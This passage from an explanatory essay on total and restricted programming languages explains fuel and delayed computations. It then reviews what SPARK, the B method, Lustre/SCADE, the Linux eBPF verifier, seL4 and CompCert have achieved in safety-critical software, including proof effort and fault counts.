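A computer that makes a billion calls per second finishes the fourth line in about three seconds but won't finish the fifth in any practical amount of time. The checker accepts the definition once, for all inputs, and doesn't warn about the difference in running time.

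Some languages restrict programs further so that their running time is visible too. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied a language whose only loop repeats a number of times fixed when the loop starts. One loop can double a number n. A second loop around it can start from 1 and double it n times, which gives 2ⁿ. A third gives a tower of n twos. A reader can therefore find a limit on the running time by looking at how deeply the loops are nested. No fixed depth is enough for the Ackermann function, so this language cannot express it. System T can, because its recursion can produce functions as well as numbers.

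A running-time limit that is a tower of twos is still too large to be useful to an engineer. In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook described a language that expresses exactly the functions a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. They divided inputs into two kinds, only one of which can control how many times a recursion repeats. The result of a recursive call always belongs to the other kind, so a loop cannot use what it has built so far to decide how long an inner loop runs. This prevents the repeated doubling that leads to 2ⁿ.

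The rule also blocks some ordinary programs. Insertion sort sets one item aside, sorts the rest of the list, and then walks along the sorted result to find that item's place. That walk is a recursion controlled by the result of another recursion, so the language rejects it, even though insertion sort takes at most about n² steps on a list of n items. In 1999 Martin Hofmann designed a type system that accepts insertion sort by tracking whether a function can make its data larger. Languages of this kind can still express every polynomial-time function, but the programmer may have to find an unfamiliar algorithm.

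Even a polynomial limit on running time may be too loose for a controller. With 1,000 sensor readings, a limit of n¹⁰ allows 10³⁰ steps. A controller that must answer every ten milliseconds needs a limit on the number of machine instructions it runs. The tank's policy is easy to time because it makes one comparison and contains no loop.

### Running programs that may not finish

A total language can run arbitrary programs if the result's type allows for there being no answer. The simplest way is to use fuel, a limit on the number of steps. *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (Greg Brown, 2024) presents a System T program that takes the code of any System T program and a number of steps, and returns the code of the result if the steps suffice. The self-reducer takes up 336 kibibytes even in condensed form, and Brown needed a 75-kibibyte Idris program to generate it.

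No single System T program can compute, from the code of every System T program, enough fuel (a number of steps) for Brown's reducer to finish. If one could, combining it with the reducer would give a complete reducer for System T written in System T, which Bauer's theorem rules out. A programmer can still prove that a certain amount of fuel is enough for a particular program, as with Euclid's algorithm.

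Fuel forces the caller to choose a number in advance. In 2005 Venanzio Capretta proposed a type that leaves the choice open. In notation like Turner's, it is codata with two cases:

```text
codata Delay a = Now a | Later (Delay a)

collatz n = if n == 1 then Now 1
            else Later (collatz (next n))
```

Here `next` does the halving or the tripling. A computation either has its answer now or needs another step. The language accepts `collatz` without a proof of the conjecture, because each recursive call comes directly after a `Later`. For 27, the program gives 111 `Later`s and then `Now 1`. A computation that never ends gives `Later` forever.

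With this type, a total language can contain an interpreter for itself or for Python. The diagonal argument no longer leads to a contradiction because, as in Python, running `d` on its own code never produces a number to add one to. It gives `Later` forever instead. In effect, this brings back the "undefined" value that Turner wanted to remove from every type, but only in types that explicitly allow it. A function whose return type is a plain number must still return one.

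The language has no general way to extract a `Nat` from a `Delay Nat`. A caller can run the computation for up to a thousand steps and then give up, which is the same as using fuel, or can prove that this particular computation reaches `Now`. No total program can decide for every delayed computation whether it will reach `Now`.

In McBride's 2015 method, a program only describes its recursive calls. Each description contains either a finished answer or a request to call the function on some input, together with what to do with the reply. For the Collatz loop at 27, the description contains a request for the answer at 82. Building it takes one step, so the checker accepts it. Someone else can then run the description with fuel, turn it into a `Delay`, or supply a proof that the chain of requests ends for a given input. McBride treats a possible endless loop like reading a file or asking the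 user a question, which a program may do if its type declares it. On this view, total languages can still express every computation, but a programmer can't promise that a function will return an answer without showing that it will.

A language can also allow general recursion but accept only terminating programs as proofs, as Lepigre (2019) describes in *PML2*. Users can even prove facts about programs not known to terminate. The current implementation still requires ordinary programs to pass a termination check before it accepts them directly, but Lepigre sees no obstacle to relaxing this requirement as long as unchecked programs cannot serve as proofs.

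### A system that runs what it has just written

Most components, such as a tank controller, never have to run a program that arrives as text, so the missing evaluator hardly matters for them. It does matter for coding agents and other systems that write programs and then run them. If such a system is written in a total language and writes programs in that same language, it cannot contain a function that is guaranteed to run every program in that language and return the result.

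A total program can still run programs that may never finish if it gives them fuel, a finite limit on the number of steps they can take. This is less restrictive than it may seem, because every real computer has finite time and engineers already stop programs that take too long. But the system then needs a sensible action for when the fuel runs out, and its safety proof must cover that case too.

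It can also write its programs in a smaller language. For the tank, the system might write rules that only compare the level with fixed limits:

```lean
inductive Rule where
  | opened
  | shut
  | ifAtLeast (limit : Nat) (yes no : Rule)

def run : Rule → Nat → Bool
  | .opened, _ => true
  | .shut,   _ => false
  | .ifAtLeast limit yes no, level =>
      if level ≥ limit then run yes level else run no level
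```

The policy that opens the valve at 6 is `.ifAtLeast 6 .opened .shut`. Lean accepts `run` because `run` calls itself only on parts of the rule, and it returns an answer for every rule the system could write. The diagonal argument does not apply, since `run` is a Lean program, not a rule. However, the system can never write a rule with a loop or a memory. A designer can add features to the small language one at a time, as long as the larger language around it can still prove that every program in the small one finishes.

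If the system needs the full language, it can compile each new program with the ordinary compiler and run it. The termination checker examines the program first, so the program will finish if the checker is right. The system cannot prove in its own language that the checker is right about every program. In Lean or Rocq, a proof that every accepted program finishes with a proper value would also show that no accepted program proves 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove that about itself. Someone has to prove the checker correct in a stronger system or trust that it is.

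## What have restricted languages achieved in trains, aircraft and operating systems?

Most restricted languages in safety-critical use leave out recursion, pointers or open-ended loops, so tools can check more of each program automatically. This trade is similar to Turner's, although most of these languages are not total in his sense. The table starts with the language that leaves the most work to people and ends with one whose checker accepts or rejects programs without human help.

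| Language | What programmers give up | What tools check | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C under NASA's JPL rules | Recursion, loops without a fixed limit, new memory after start-up | Limits on loops and memory | Review and test everything else |
| SPARK, a subset of Ada | Functions with side effects, unrestricted pointers | Most possible overflows and similar errors | Write specifications and help with hard proofs |
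| B0, the code level of the B method | Recursion, pointers, floating-point numbers | Most of the proof that code matches its specification | Write the specification and finish the proof |
| Lustre | All loops and recursion, variables that can be overwritten | Fixed memory, bounded time per step | Design the equations |
| eBPF | Long loops, long programs, some safe programs | Memory safety and termination | Rewrite rejected programs |

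Proof assistants can establish much more about a program. People used them to verify the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, but had to write most of each proof themselves.

Wide use of a restricted language shows that engineers and regulators accept it, but not that the restrictions prevented faults, because the same projects usually had careful specifications, experienced staff and extensive testing. Better evidence comes from projects that counted the faults each method found, or kept looking for faults after finishing the proof.

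### Ten rules for C

The mildest kind of restriction leaves the language unchanged and limits what programmers may write in it. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), published ten rules for safety-critical C. They ban recursion and any request for new memory after startup. Every loop must have a fixed upper limit on its number of rounds that a tool can confirm from the program text. The exception is a loop meant to run forever, such as a scheduler, which the programmer must show can't end.

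The Zune's calendar loop breaks the rule on loops. A programmer who followed the rule might have allowed 100 rounds, one for each year from 1980 to 2079, and reported an error after that. On 31 December 2008 the player would have used up its rounds and reported the error instead of freezing. This limit is the same idea as fuel, except that a coding standard requires it rather than the compiler.

JPL based its 2009 coding standard on these rules and applied it to the flight software of Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in 2012. The landing is only weak evidence that the rules work, since the team also relied on several code analysers, reviews and long test campaigns.

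### SPARK, from a ship's flight deck to air traffic control

SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language common in military and embedded systems, and a tool enforces its restrictions. The 1990s version had no recursion, pointers, exception handlers or functions with side effects. The designers have since allowed some of these features. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) describes how SPARK gained pointers in 2019, provided that only one pointer at a time can be used to change a piece of data. SPARK now also allows recursive functions, with a decreasing measure to show that they terminate.

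Suppose that a SPARK programmer writes a procedure that adds water to the tank:

```ada
subtype Tank_Level is Integer range 0 .. 10;
subtype Flow is Integer range 0 .. 2;

procedure Fill (Level : in out Tank_Level; Inflow : Flow)
  with Pre => Level <= 8
is
begin
  Level := Level + Inflow;
end Fill;
```

The tool generates a proof obligation from the assignment, which is a formula that must be true for the program to be correct. Here the formula is that a level of at most 8 plus an inflow of at most 2 lies between 0 and 10, and an automatic solver proves it immediately. Without the `Pre` line, the proof would fail for level 9 and inflow 2. Because that line is a precondition, the tool must also prove that the level is at most 8 wherever the program calls `Fill`.

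A project can choose how much to prove. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) lists five levels:

| Level | What the tool has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the subset |
| Bronze | Every variable has a value before the program reads it, and no two names refer to the same data in a harmful way |
| Silver | No overflow, division by zero or access outside an array |
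| Gold | Selected properties, such as "the alarm sounds when the reading is too high" |
| Platinum | The complete specification |

The largest well-documented case at the Silver level is iFACTS, which predicts aircraft paths and warns British air traffic controllers of conflicts. It went into service in 2011. Bishop (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*, quotes figures from Roderick Chapman, one of SPARK's developers. The system had about 250,000 lines of code and 152,927 proof obligations, of which the tools proved 98.76% automatically. Bishop calculated that this left 1,896 for people to deal with, and in Bishop's experience such reviews take days. A complete proof run took three hours on ordinary hardware, and a rerun after a small change took about 15 minutes, so programmers repeated the proof before submitting each change.

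A smaller project, SHOLIS, gives better evidence on faults. The system warns a ship's crew when conditions are too dangerous for a helicopter to take off or land. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports where the developers found each of about 330 faults during 19 person-years of work. The team wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved properties of it, for example that every operation covers all its possible inputs. Meanwhile, other engineers spent similar effort writing about 300 pages of system tests from the same specification. The proofs exposed 50 faults in the specification, and writing the tests exposed four.

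That result favours proof, but it concerns a specification language, not the restrictions of SPARK. The code produced about 9,000 proof obligations, of which the tools proved 6,800. Proof found more faults per day of work than unit testing, even though much of the unit testing had come first and removed the easier ones. Most of the faults that proof found were overflows and similar errors in very unlikely circumstances. Proof also revealed a sequence of events that broke one of the safety invariants, and a developer reproduced that sequence by pressing a few buttons on the test system. Testing was needed to find faults in two critical calculations with fractions, because SPARK's proof rules could not represent rounding errors precisely enough.

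King and colleagues worked on the project or closely with it, and they did not rank the faults by severity. They caution that one project cannot settle the matter, but they compared methods on the same software, which few industrial reports do. They also report that because SPARK did not then allow recursion, a simple analysis could work out the most stack memory the program would ever need.

Proof at the Silver level does not show that a program computes the right result. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and prove cryptographic software in SPARK. One encoding routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme. The tool proved the routine free of run-time errors, and it passed the published tests for the smallest version. Tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

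Platinum would cover such a fault if the specification were right, but it takes far more work. For a library of balanced search trees, Chapman and colleagues report that the specifications were twice as long as the code, and that the material needed only to help the solver was another five times as long as the code. A change to the program or the tool can also break some of these automatic proofs, which people then have to repair. Most industrial users aim for a lower level. When the makers of the Eurofighter Typhoon adopted SPARK for its most critical software in the early 1990s, they used only the subset and the data-flow checks. The chip company NVIDIA has used SPARK in firmware since 2019, but its adoption doesn't show that the firmware has fewer faults.

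### The B method on Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with no drivers, so software had to keep trains apart and stop them when they went too fast. Engineers developed the safety-critical part with the B method. They first specified the program using sets and logic, then rewrote it in steps, called refinements, until it contained only what an ordinary computer can run. This last level, called B0, has no sets and no statements about "all" or "some" items (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*).

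Suppose the specification keeps a set of the track sections, or blocks, that trains occupy. A computer can store this as an array with one true-or-false flag per block. Marking block b as occupied then has two versions and a rule that links them:

```text
specification:  occupied := occupied ∪ {b}
code:           flag(b) := TRUE
link:           occupied = { x | flag(x) = TRUE }
```

The tool generates a proof obligation that if the link holds before both versions run, it holds afterwards. After they run, the set contains b and the flag for b is true, while nothing has changed for any other block. The link is therefore an invariant, and anything proved about the set also holds for the array. If a programmer wrote `FALSE` by mistake, the proof would fail on block b.

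Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report that line 14 needed over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created B, counted 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved about 92% of them, and people proved the rest in roughly seven person-months. Lecomte and colleagues write that after the proof was complete, nobody found a bug in this software during functional validation, integration, testing on the line or the years of operation that followed.

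Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, the company behind the main B tool, and no version of line 14 was built without B for comparison. But the claim is about much more than the use of B, because three rounds of testing found no faults in the proved code. The claim covers the step from specification to code, where B applies.

Siemens later used the same approach for the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, and Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) breaks down the work. The tools proved 97% of the project's 43,600 proof obligations, partly because another tool wrote 64% of the B text by applying standard refinements, such as replacing a set with an array. The generated code ran about 10% less efficiently. The developers wrote no unit tests. Proof took roughly 27% of all labour, and reading the requirements and asking questions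 about them took about 18%. The slides recommend the process for logical software without floating-point numbers.

Like the tank's proof, a proof about trains depends on a description of the world. In *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the San Juan metro, whose proved software assumed facts about the track layout. Siemens had to check these against the real network separately, and the B prover ran out of memory on about 80 of them. The team then used ProB, which evaluates such statements directly on the data. Lecomte and colleagues report that checking a line's data by hand, up to 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, used to take about six months. A computer can do it in minutes once engineers have written the rules in B's notation.

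Railways suit this method unusually well. A train moves along a known track, the rule that two trains must not share a section is far older than computers, and the software can apply the emergency brake when it cannot confirm that the train is safe. Manufacturers also reuse their proved models. One Alstom product developed with B runs on more than 100 metro lines, so the work of proving it is spread over all of them.

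B has spread much less outside railways. In a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics, engineers used a related notation, Event-B, to derive circuit designs from proved specifications. The circuits passed their tests, but the approach found no market, partly because each design required dozens of refinements and the company's best specialists. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that industry adopts formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make some task about ten times faster.

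### Lustre and SCADE in aircraft

Lustre gives up more than SPARK or B, since it has no loops, no recursion and no variables that a program can overwrite. Every variable is a stream with one value per step, and a program is a set of equations between streams. This Lustre program controls the tank's valve and counts how many steps in a row the valve has been open:

```lustre
node control (level : int) returns (valve : bool; count : int);
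let
  valve = level >= 6;
  count = if valve then (0 -> pre count) + 1 else 0;
tel
```

`pre count` is the value of `count` at the previous step. There is no previous step at the start, so `0 -> pre count` supplies a 0 there. With a steady inflow of 2, the program produces these values:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `level` | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
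| `valve` | shut | shut | shut | open | shut | open | open | shut |
| `count` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the tank model, the valve never stays open for more than two steps in a row, so a count of 3 would mean that the real pipe or drain no longer matches the model.

Two checks replace the termination checker. The causality check rejects any stream whose current value depends on itself. The equation x = x + 1, which led to 0 = 1 in a functional language, fails this check, while `x = 0 -> pre x + 1` passes and counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. If no stream depends on itself, the compiler can order the equations so that the program computes each value before another equation uses it. Like a termination checker, the causality check rejects some harmless programs. If x is "y when c is true, otherwise 0" and y is "1 when c is true, otherwise x", then x and y never depend on each other at the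 same time, but the check rejects them because each equation refers to the other.

The clock check deals with streams that run at different speeds. *Secure Information Flow Typing in LUSTRE* (2022) explains that each stream has a clock, a stream of true-or-false values that determines when the original stream has a value. Suppose a program added the level to a second stream that keeps only every second reading. The tenth sum would need the tenth reading and the twentieth, so the program would have to store readings while it waited. After 1,000 steps it would be storing 500 readings, and the number would keep growing. The compiler rejects the addition because the clocks differ.

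After these checks, the compiler can turn the program into a short piece of C, which a loop outside it runs once per step:

```c
static int previous = 0;

void control_step(int level, bool *valve, int *count) {
  *valve = level >= 6;
  *count = *valve ? previous + 1 : 0;
  previous = *count;
}
```

The program stores one number between steps, however long it runs. The code for a step contains no loop, so a tool can find its longest possible running time by adding up the instructions on its longest path. Lustre's design assumes that each step finishes before the next input arrives, and engineers can check this once they know the longest running time.

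These checks don't cover the size of numbers. If each step took ten milliseconds and the valve stayed open for about 248 days, `count` would exceed the largest signed 32-bit integer. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered periodic restarts of Boeing 787 aircraft because a software counter in their generator controls overflowed after 248 days of continuous power.

Lustre reached industry mainly through SCADE, a commercial version in which engineers draw the equations as diagrams. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) describes Lustre as today's most used classical language of its kind, particularly through SCADE in aviation. Airbus has used SCADE for flight control software, including on the A380.

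The regular form of such programs makes further checks easier. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser developed by Patrick Cousot's group in Paris, examined the main flight control program of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C that a tool had mostly generated from diagrams. In under an hour and a half, and with no false alarms, it proved that the program contained no overflows, divisions by zero or similar errors. Its developers had tailored it to programs like this one, which have one endless loop, no recursion and no dynamic memory allocation. The result is good evidence that restrictions make automatic proof practical. SCADE's wide use does not show whether aircraft software written in it has had fewer faults.

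### What aviation standards accept in place of tests

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States assess airborne software against DO-178C, a standard from 2011. It lists objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements, and more of them apply where a failure would do more harm. It does not require proof or a restricted language.

A supplement, DO-333, explains when formal proof counts towards these objectives. The developer must show that the method never reports a false property as proved and must justify every assumption. Proof can then replace some reviews and tests. For example, Lecomte and colleagues describe proving a small unit of code correct instead of testing it, which Airbus had already done for parts of the A380's software under the previous standard. Some tests on the real aircraft computer are always needed, because a proof about source code doesn't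 cover the hardware. Jaloyan (2017) notes in *Safe Pointers in SPARK 2014* that developers can use SPARK's tools to meet the requirements of both documents.

*Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) reports that SCADE's compiler is qualified under DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, for uses such as avionics. The developer of an aircraft system can therefore skip much of the checking of the generated C against the diagrams it came from. For a manufacturer, this saving may be a stronger reason to choose SCADE than any expected drop in faults.

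### The Linux eBPF verifier

Metro and aircraft developers control both the program and its requirements. Checking is harder for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what the computer is doing. A faulty program could crash the whole machine, so before the kernel runs any program, a component called the verifier must establish, without human help, that the program stays within its memory and finishes.

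The verifier checks every possible path through the program, one instruction at a time. Until 2019 it rejected all loops. It now follows each loop one iteration at a time, and *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the limit as one million instructions, or 4,096 for unprivileged users. A loop of ten instructions that runs 1,000 times counts as 10,000 instructions towards the limit. The same loop run 200,000 times exceeds it, although a computer would finish it in about a millisecond. Branches can also exceed the limit, since 20 "if" statements in a row can create over a million paths. To reduce the number of instructions it checks, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already checked.

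The verifier records the possible values of every register, a storage place in the processor, along each path through the program. It rejects a program that reads a number from 0 to 255 out of a network packet and uses it as a position in an array of 16 items. If the program first stops whenever the number is above 15, the remaining range is 0 to 15, and the verifier allows the access. The verifier also records which binary digits of a value are known. For example, the pattern 01x0, with x unknown, stands for 4 or 6.

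If the verifier computes a range wrongly, an attacker can use the error to take over the machine. Suppose it calculates that a register holds 0 when the real value is 1. The attacker's program multiplies the register by 10,000 and uses the result as a position in a block of memory. The verifier computes 0 and allows the access, but the program reaches 10,000 bytes past the start of the block. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used such an error to gain full control of an Ubuntu Linux system from an ordinary account. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that eBPF's developers no longer try to support programs from unprivileged users, so in practice the verifier now guards against mistakes more than against attackers.

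Researchers have since applied proof to the verifier itself. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that, in kernels up to version 7.1-rc1, a tool called Agni proved the range calculations for arithmetic and branches sound, meaning that the real value always lies within the calculated range. But the proof assumed that at least one real value fits everything the verifier has recorded, which is untrue on a path that can never run. For example, the known binary digits may show that a register holds exactly 15 while its range is still 0 to 15. On the branch for "at most 10", the range shrinks to 0 to 10, which contradicts the digits. The verifier then reset the register to "any value" and continued along the impossible path instead of dropping it, so it could reject the program over code that would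 never run.

Errors of this sort affected Linux for more than three years. In one case, after machines restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking tool, and a whole cluster of servers lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised a fast test for such contradictions and verified its central operation with Lean and an automatic solver. The kernel has adopted that operation.

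Other rejections result from the verifier's design. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that fills an 800-byte buffer in two steps. The first step writes n bytes, and the second writes at most 800 − n bytes directly after them, so the program never writes past the end. But the verifier records a range for each number separately. The second write's starting position and length each have a range of 0 to 800, so the verifier adds the two maximums to get 1,600 and rejects the program.

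Jia and colleagues studied 72 changes that developers of three eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that was too complex for the verifier. In 22 cases the developers rewrote source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could analyze. One research project needed seven programs for a job that should have taken two. These cases show the extra work the restrictions create, but not how often the verifier rejects a safe program, because Jia and colleagues looked only for changes that dealt with verifier problems.

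Users keep finding new purposes for eBPF, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly difficult to keep correct. The contrast with line 14 suggests that B succeeded partly because the requirements were narrow and changed slowly.

Jia and colleagues propose dropping the verifier. In their system, Rex, people write kernel programs in a safe subset of Rust. The Rust compiler enforces most of the memory rules, and a timer stops any program that runs too long. Programs can therefore use ordinary loops, but the kernel's safety depends on the Rust compiler, and the kernel has to clean up after any program it stops halfway.

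Another approach keeps the verifier but supplements it with proofs. When the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe, a solver outside the kernel searches for a proof and delivers it as a proof certificate, which a simpler program inside the kernel checks. For the 800-byte buffer, the certificate has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the existing certificate checker of BCF, a research add-on. It accepted some steps without checking them, so a forged certificate could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, began as a functional program in Lean. They proved that it accepts only valid certificates, that a C version behaves the same way, and that checking always ends within a time proportional to the size of the input. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted all those that BCF's checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones it had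 rejected, and ran 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel.

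## What have proof assistants delivered, and how much human work did it take?

From about 2005, small teams used proof assistants to build an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library that other software now relies on. Nearly all the faults that testers and professional hackers later found in such programs were in parts the proofs didn't cover. The proofs took a lot of work. The kernel needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code, and over half of the effort on the kernel's own proof went into invariants. Proving that every function finishes seems to have taken little effort by comparison.

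### seL4, from specification to machine code

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and processor time for all other programs, so one fault in it can crash or expose the whole machine. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. In 2009, developers in Sydney finished using the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that 7,500 lines of C in their microkernel, seL4, do what a specification requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in total, and the proof ran to 200,000 lines.

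Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe four versions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. The choice of which program runs next shows how they differ:

| Version | What it describes | How it chooses the next program |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | The effect of each request to the kernel | Any program that is ready to run |
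| Executable specification | Data structures and algorithms | The first program in the highest-priority queue that isn't empty |
| C code | Memory layout and pointers | Follow the pointer to the head of that queue |
| Machine code | Processor instructions | Load an address from memory |

As in the B method, a refinement proof links two versions by showing that the less detailed one allows everything the more detailed one can do. The proofs linking the versions down to C date from 2009. The proof linking C to machine code followed in 2013 and relied partly on automatic solvers.

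Refinement saves work on later proofs. The team proved, for the short abstract specification, that no program can change data without permission. Because the C code refines that specification, the result also holds for the code. The proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimates is about a tenth of what a direct proof about the C code would have taken.

Confidentiality was harder because refinement does not preserve it. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. A kernel that picks program A when a secret bit is 1 and program B when it is 0 satisfies the specification, but anyone who can see which program runs learns the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler and proving confidentiality brought the total to 40.7 person-months.

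The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell. The developers kept to a subset of the language that a tool could translate into Isabelle, and proved that all the specification's functions terminate. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell's supporting software is much bigger than the kernel and its automatic memory management is unsuitable for real-time use. A separate analysis of the machine code calculated the longest time each request to the kernel can take.

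The developers also restricted how they wrote the kernel. The verified version runs on a single processor core, responds to interrupts only at a few chosen points, and leaves decisions about memory to the programs that run on it. For most requests, the kernel first runs checks that change nothing and then an execution phase that cannot fail, so nobody has to prove that it correctly undoes a half-finished operation. These conventions made proof easier in much the same way as the rules of SPARK or Lustre, though no compiler enforced them.

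Student projects and early work on an Intel version had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel before the proof of the C code began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. In one place, the code checked for "no interrupt" by comparing the hardware's signal with zero, although the hardware sends 255. A dedicated test campaign would probably have found more than the 16 defects that came from ordinary use.

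The verified kernel is nearly as fast as similar unverified kernels. It takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, while an older one takes 206. An earlier optimised version of the verified kernel took 224 cycles, but the proof exposed faults in rare cases. The checks added to fix them raised the figure to 259, and the team then optimised the kernel further to bring it down to 227.

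### What the kernel cost to prove and to change

Klein and colleagues broke down the effort in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the executable specification to C | 3 |
| Later proof for faster message passing | 0.4 |
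| Later security proofs | 4.1 |
| Later link to machine code | 2 |

Invariants took up 80% of the 8 person-years spent linking the two specifications. For example, the kernel keeps waiting programs in a list where each entry points to the next and previous entries. One invariant is that these pointers agree. The team had to prove that adding an entry restores this invariant and that no other pointer operation in the kernel can damage the list. A new invariant can therefore require proofs about code throughout the kernel.

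seL4's original design, code and proof cost $362 per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb is $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, and even the highest level doesn't require a proof that the code matches the design. The comparison is rough because a commercial developer may also pay for documentation and outside assessment that a research group can skip. An unverified microkernel from a similar university setting cost a third to a half as much as seL4, according to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the seL4 group's blog.

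The team that built the first kernel forecast that a second would take only 8 person-years in total, since it could reuse the tools and experience. That would be about twice what a standard estimating tool predicts for ordinary development.

Changes to a verified program are a separate expense, and the number of changed lines is a poor guide to it:

| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
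|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions for replies | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row shows why. Programs on seL4 hold permissions called capabilities, which the kernel originally created and deleted only under carefully controlled conditions. The new kind of capability is created whenever a program receives a message and deleted after one use. Many invariants about capabilities had depended on the old conditions, and the team had to change the ones that were no longer true and prove the new versions for the entire kernel.

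Verification occasionally makes a change easier. In one case, developers used a proved invariant to cut an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. They also report that after the proof they no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

### CompCert and the search for compiler bugs

A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. If a faulty compiler translates `level >= 6` as `level > 6`, the tank's valve stays shut at level 6, even though the proof about the source code is valid.

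CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a proof in Rocq, then called Coq, that it does not introduce such errors. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, calls this property semantic preservation:

```text
If    compile(S) = OK(C)
and   S has behaviour B
and   B is not "going wrong"
then  C has behaviour B
```

S is the source program and C is the compiled code. A program's behaviour is its inputs and outputs, and whether it ends, runs forever or goes wrong, for example by reading outside an array. The compiler itself is a total function.

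CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover programs that go wrong. It also allows the compiler to return an error instead of code, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, just as a sorting program that always returned an empty list would satisfy a specification that only required the output to be in order. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people need.

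The verified part of the compiler works in 14 passes, each of which makes a small change. Leroy proved that each pass preserves behaviour, so the whole sequence does too. One pass assigns the program's variables to the processor's few registers, and two variables in use at the same time must not share a register. Finding a good assignment takes a clever algorithm whose correctness is hard to prove, so CompCert uses an unverified program to find the assignment and a small verified one to check it. If the check fails, compilation stops, so a bug in the unverified program can prevent a program from compiling but can't produce wrong code.

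The CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% define the compiler, 10% define the meaning of its languages, and 76% are proof. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives later totals of 4 person-years and 50,000 lines. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran more than twice as fast as code from GCC, a standard compiler, with optimisation off. It was 7% slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation and 12% slower at the second. CompCert now covers almost all of the 2011 version of C, on four families of processor.

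*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes an unusually hard independent test of CompCert and other C compilers. The researchers built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared their outputs, then investigated any compiler that disagreed with the majority. Over three years they reported 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on some valid programs.

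CompCert had bugs too. Six were in the unverified part that first reads and simplifies the C code. One of these made an expression comparing −1 with 0 or 1 give the wrong answer. Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the oversized numbers.

Leroy then extended the verified part of the compiler. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time spent testing it. It had none of the middle-pass errors that Yang and colleagues had found in every other compiler.

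CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, another major compiler, so it has fewer complicated passes that could contain bugs. But this cannot fully explain the result, because Csmith found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off. A more serious limit is that the random programs contained no recursion, floating-point numbers or function pointers, so the evidence for those features comes from the proof alone.

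### Hackers against a quadcopter and a helicopter

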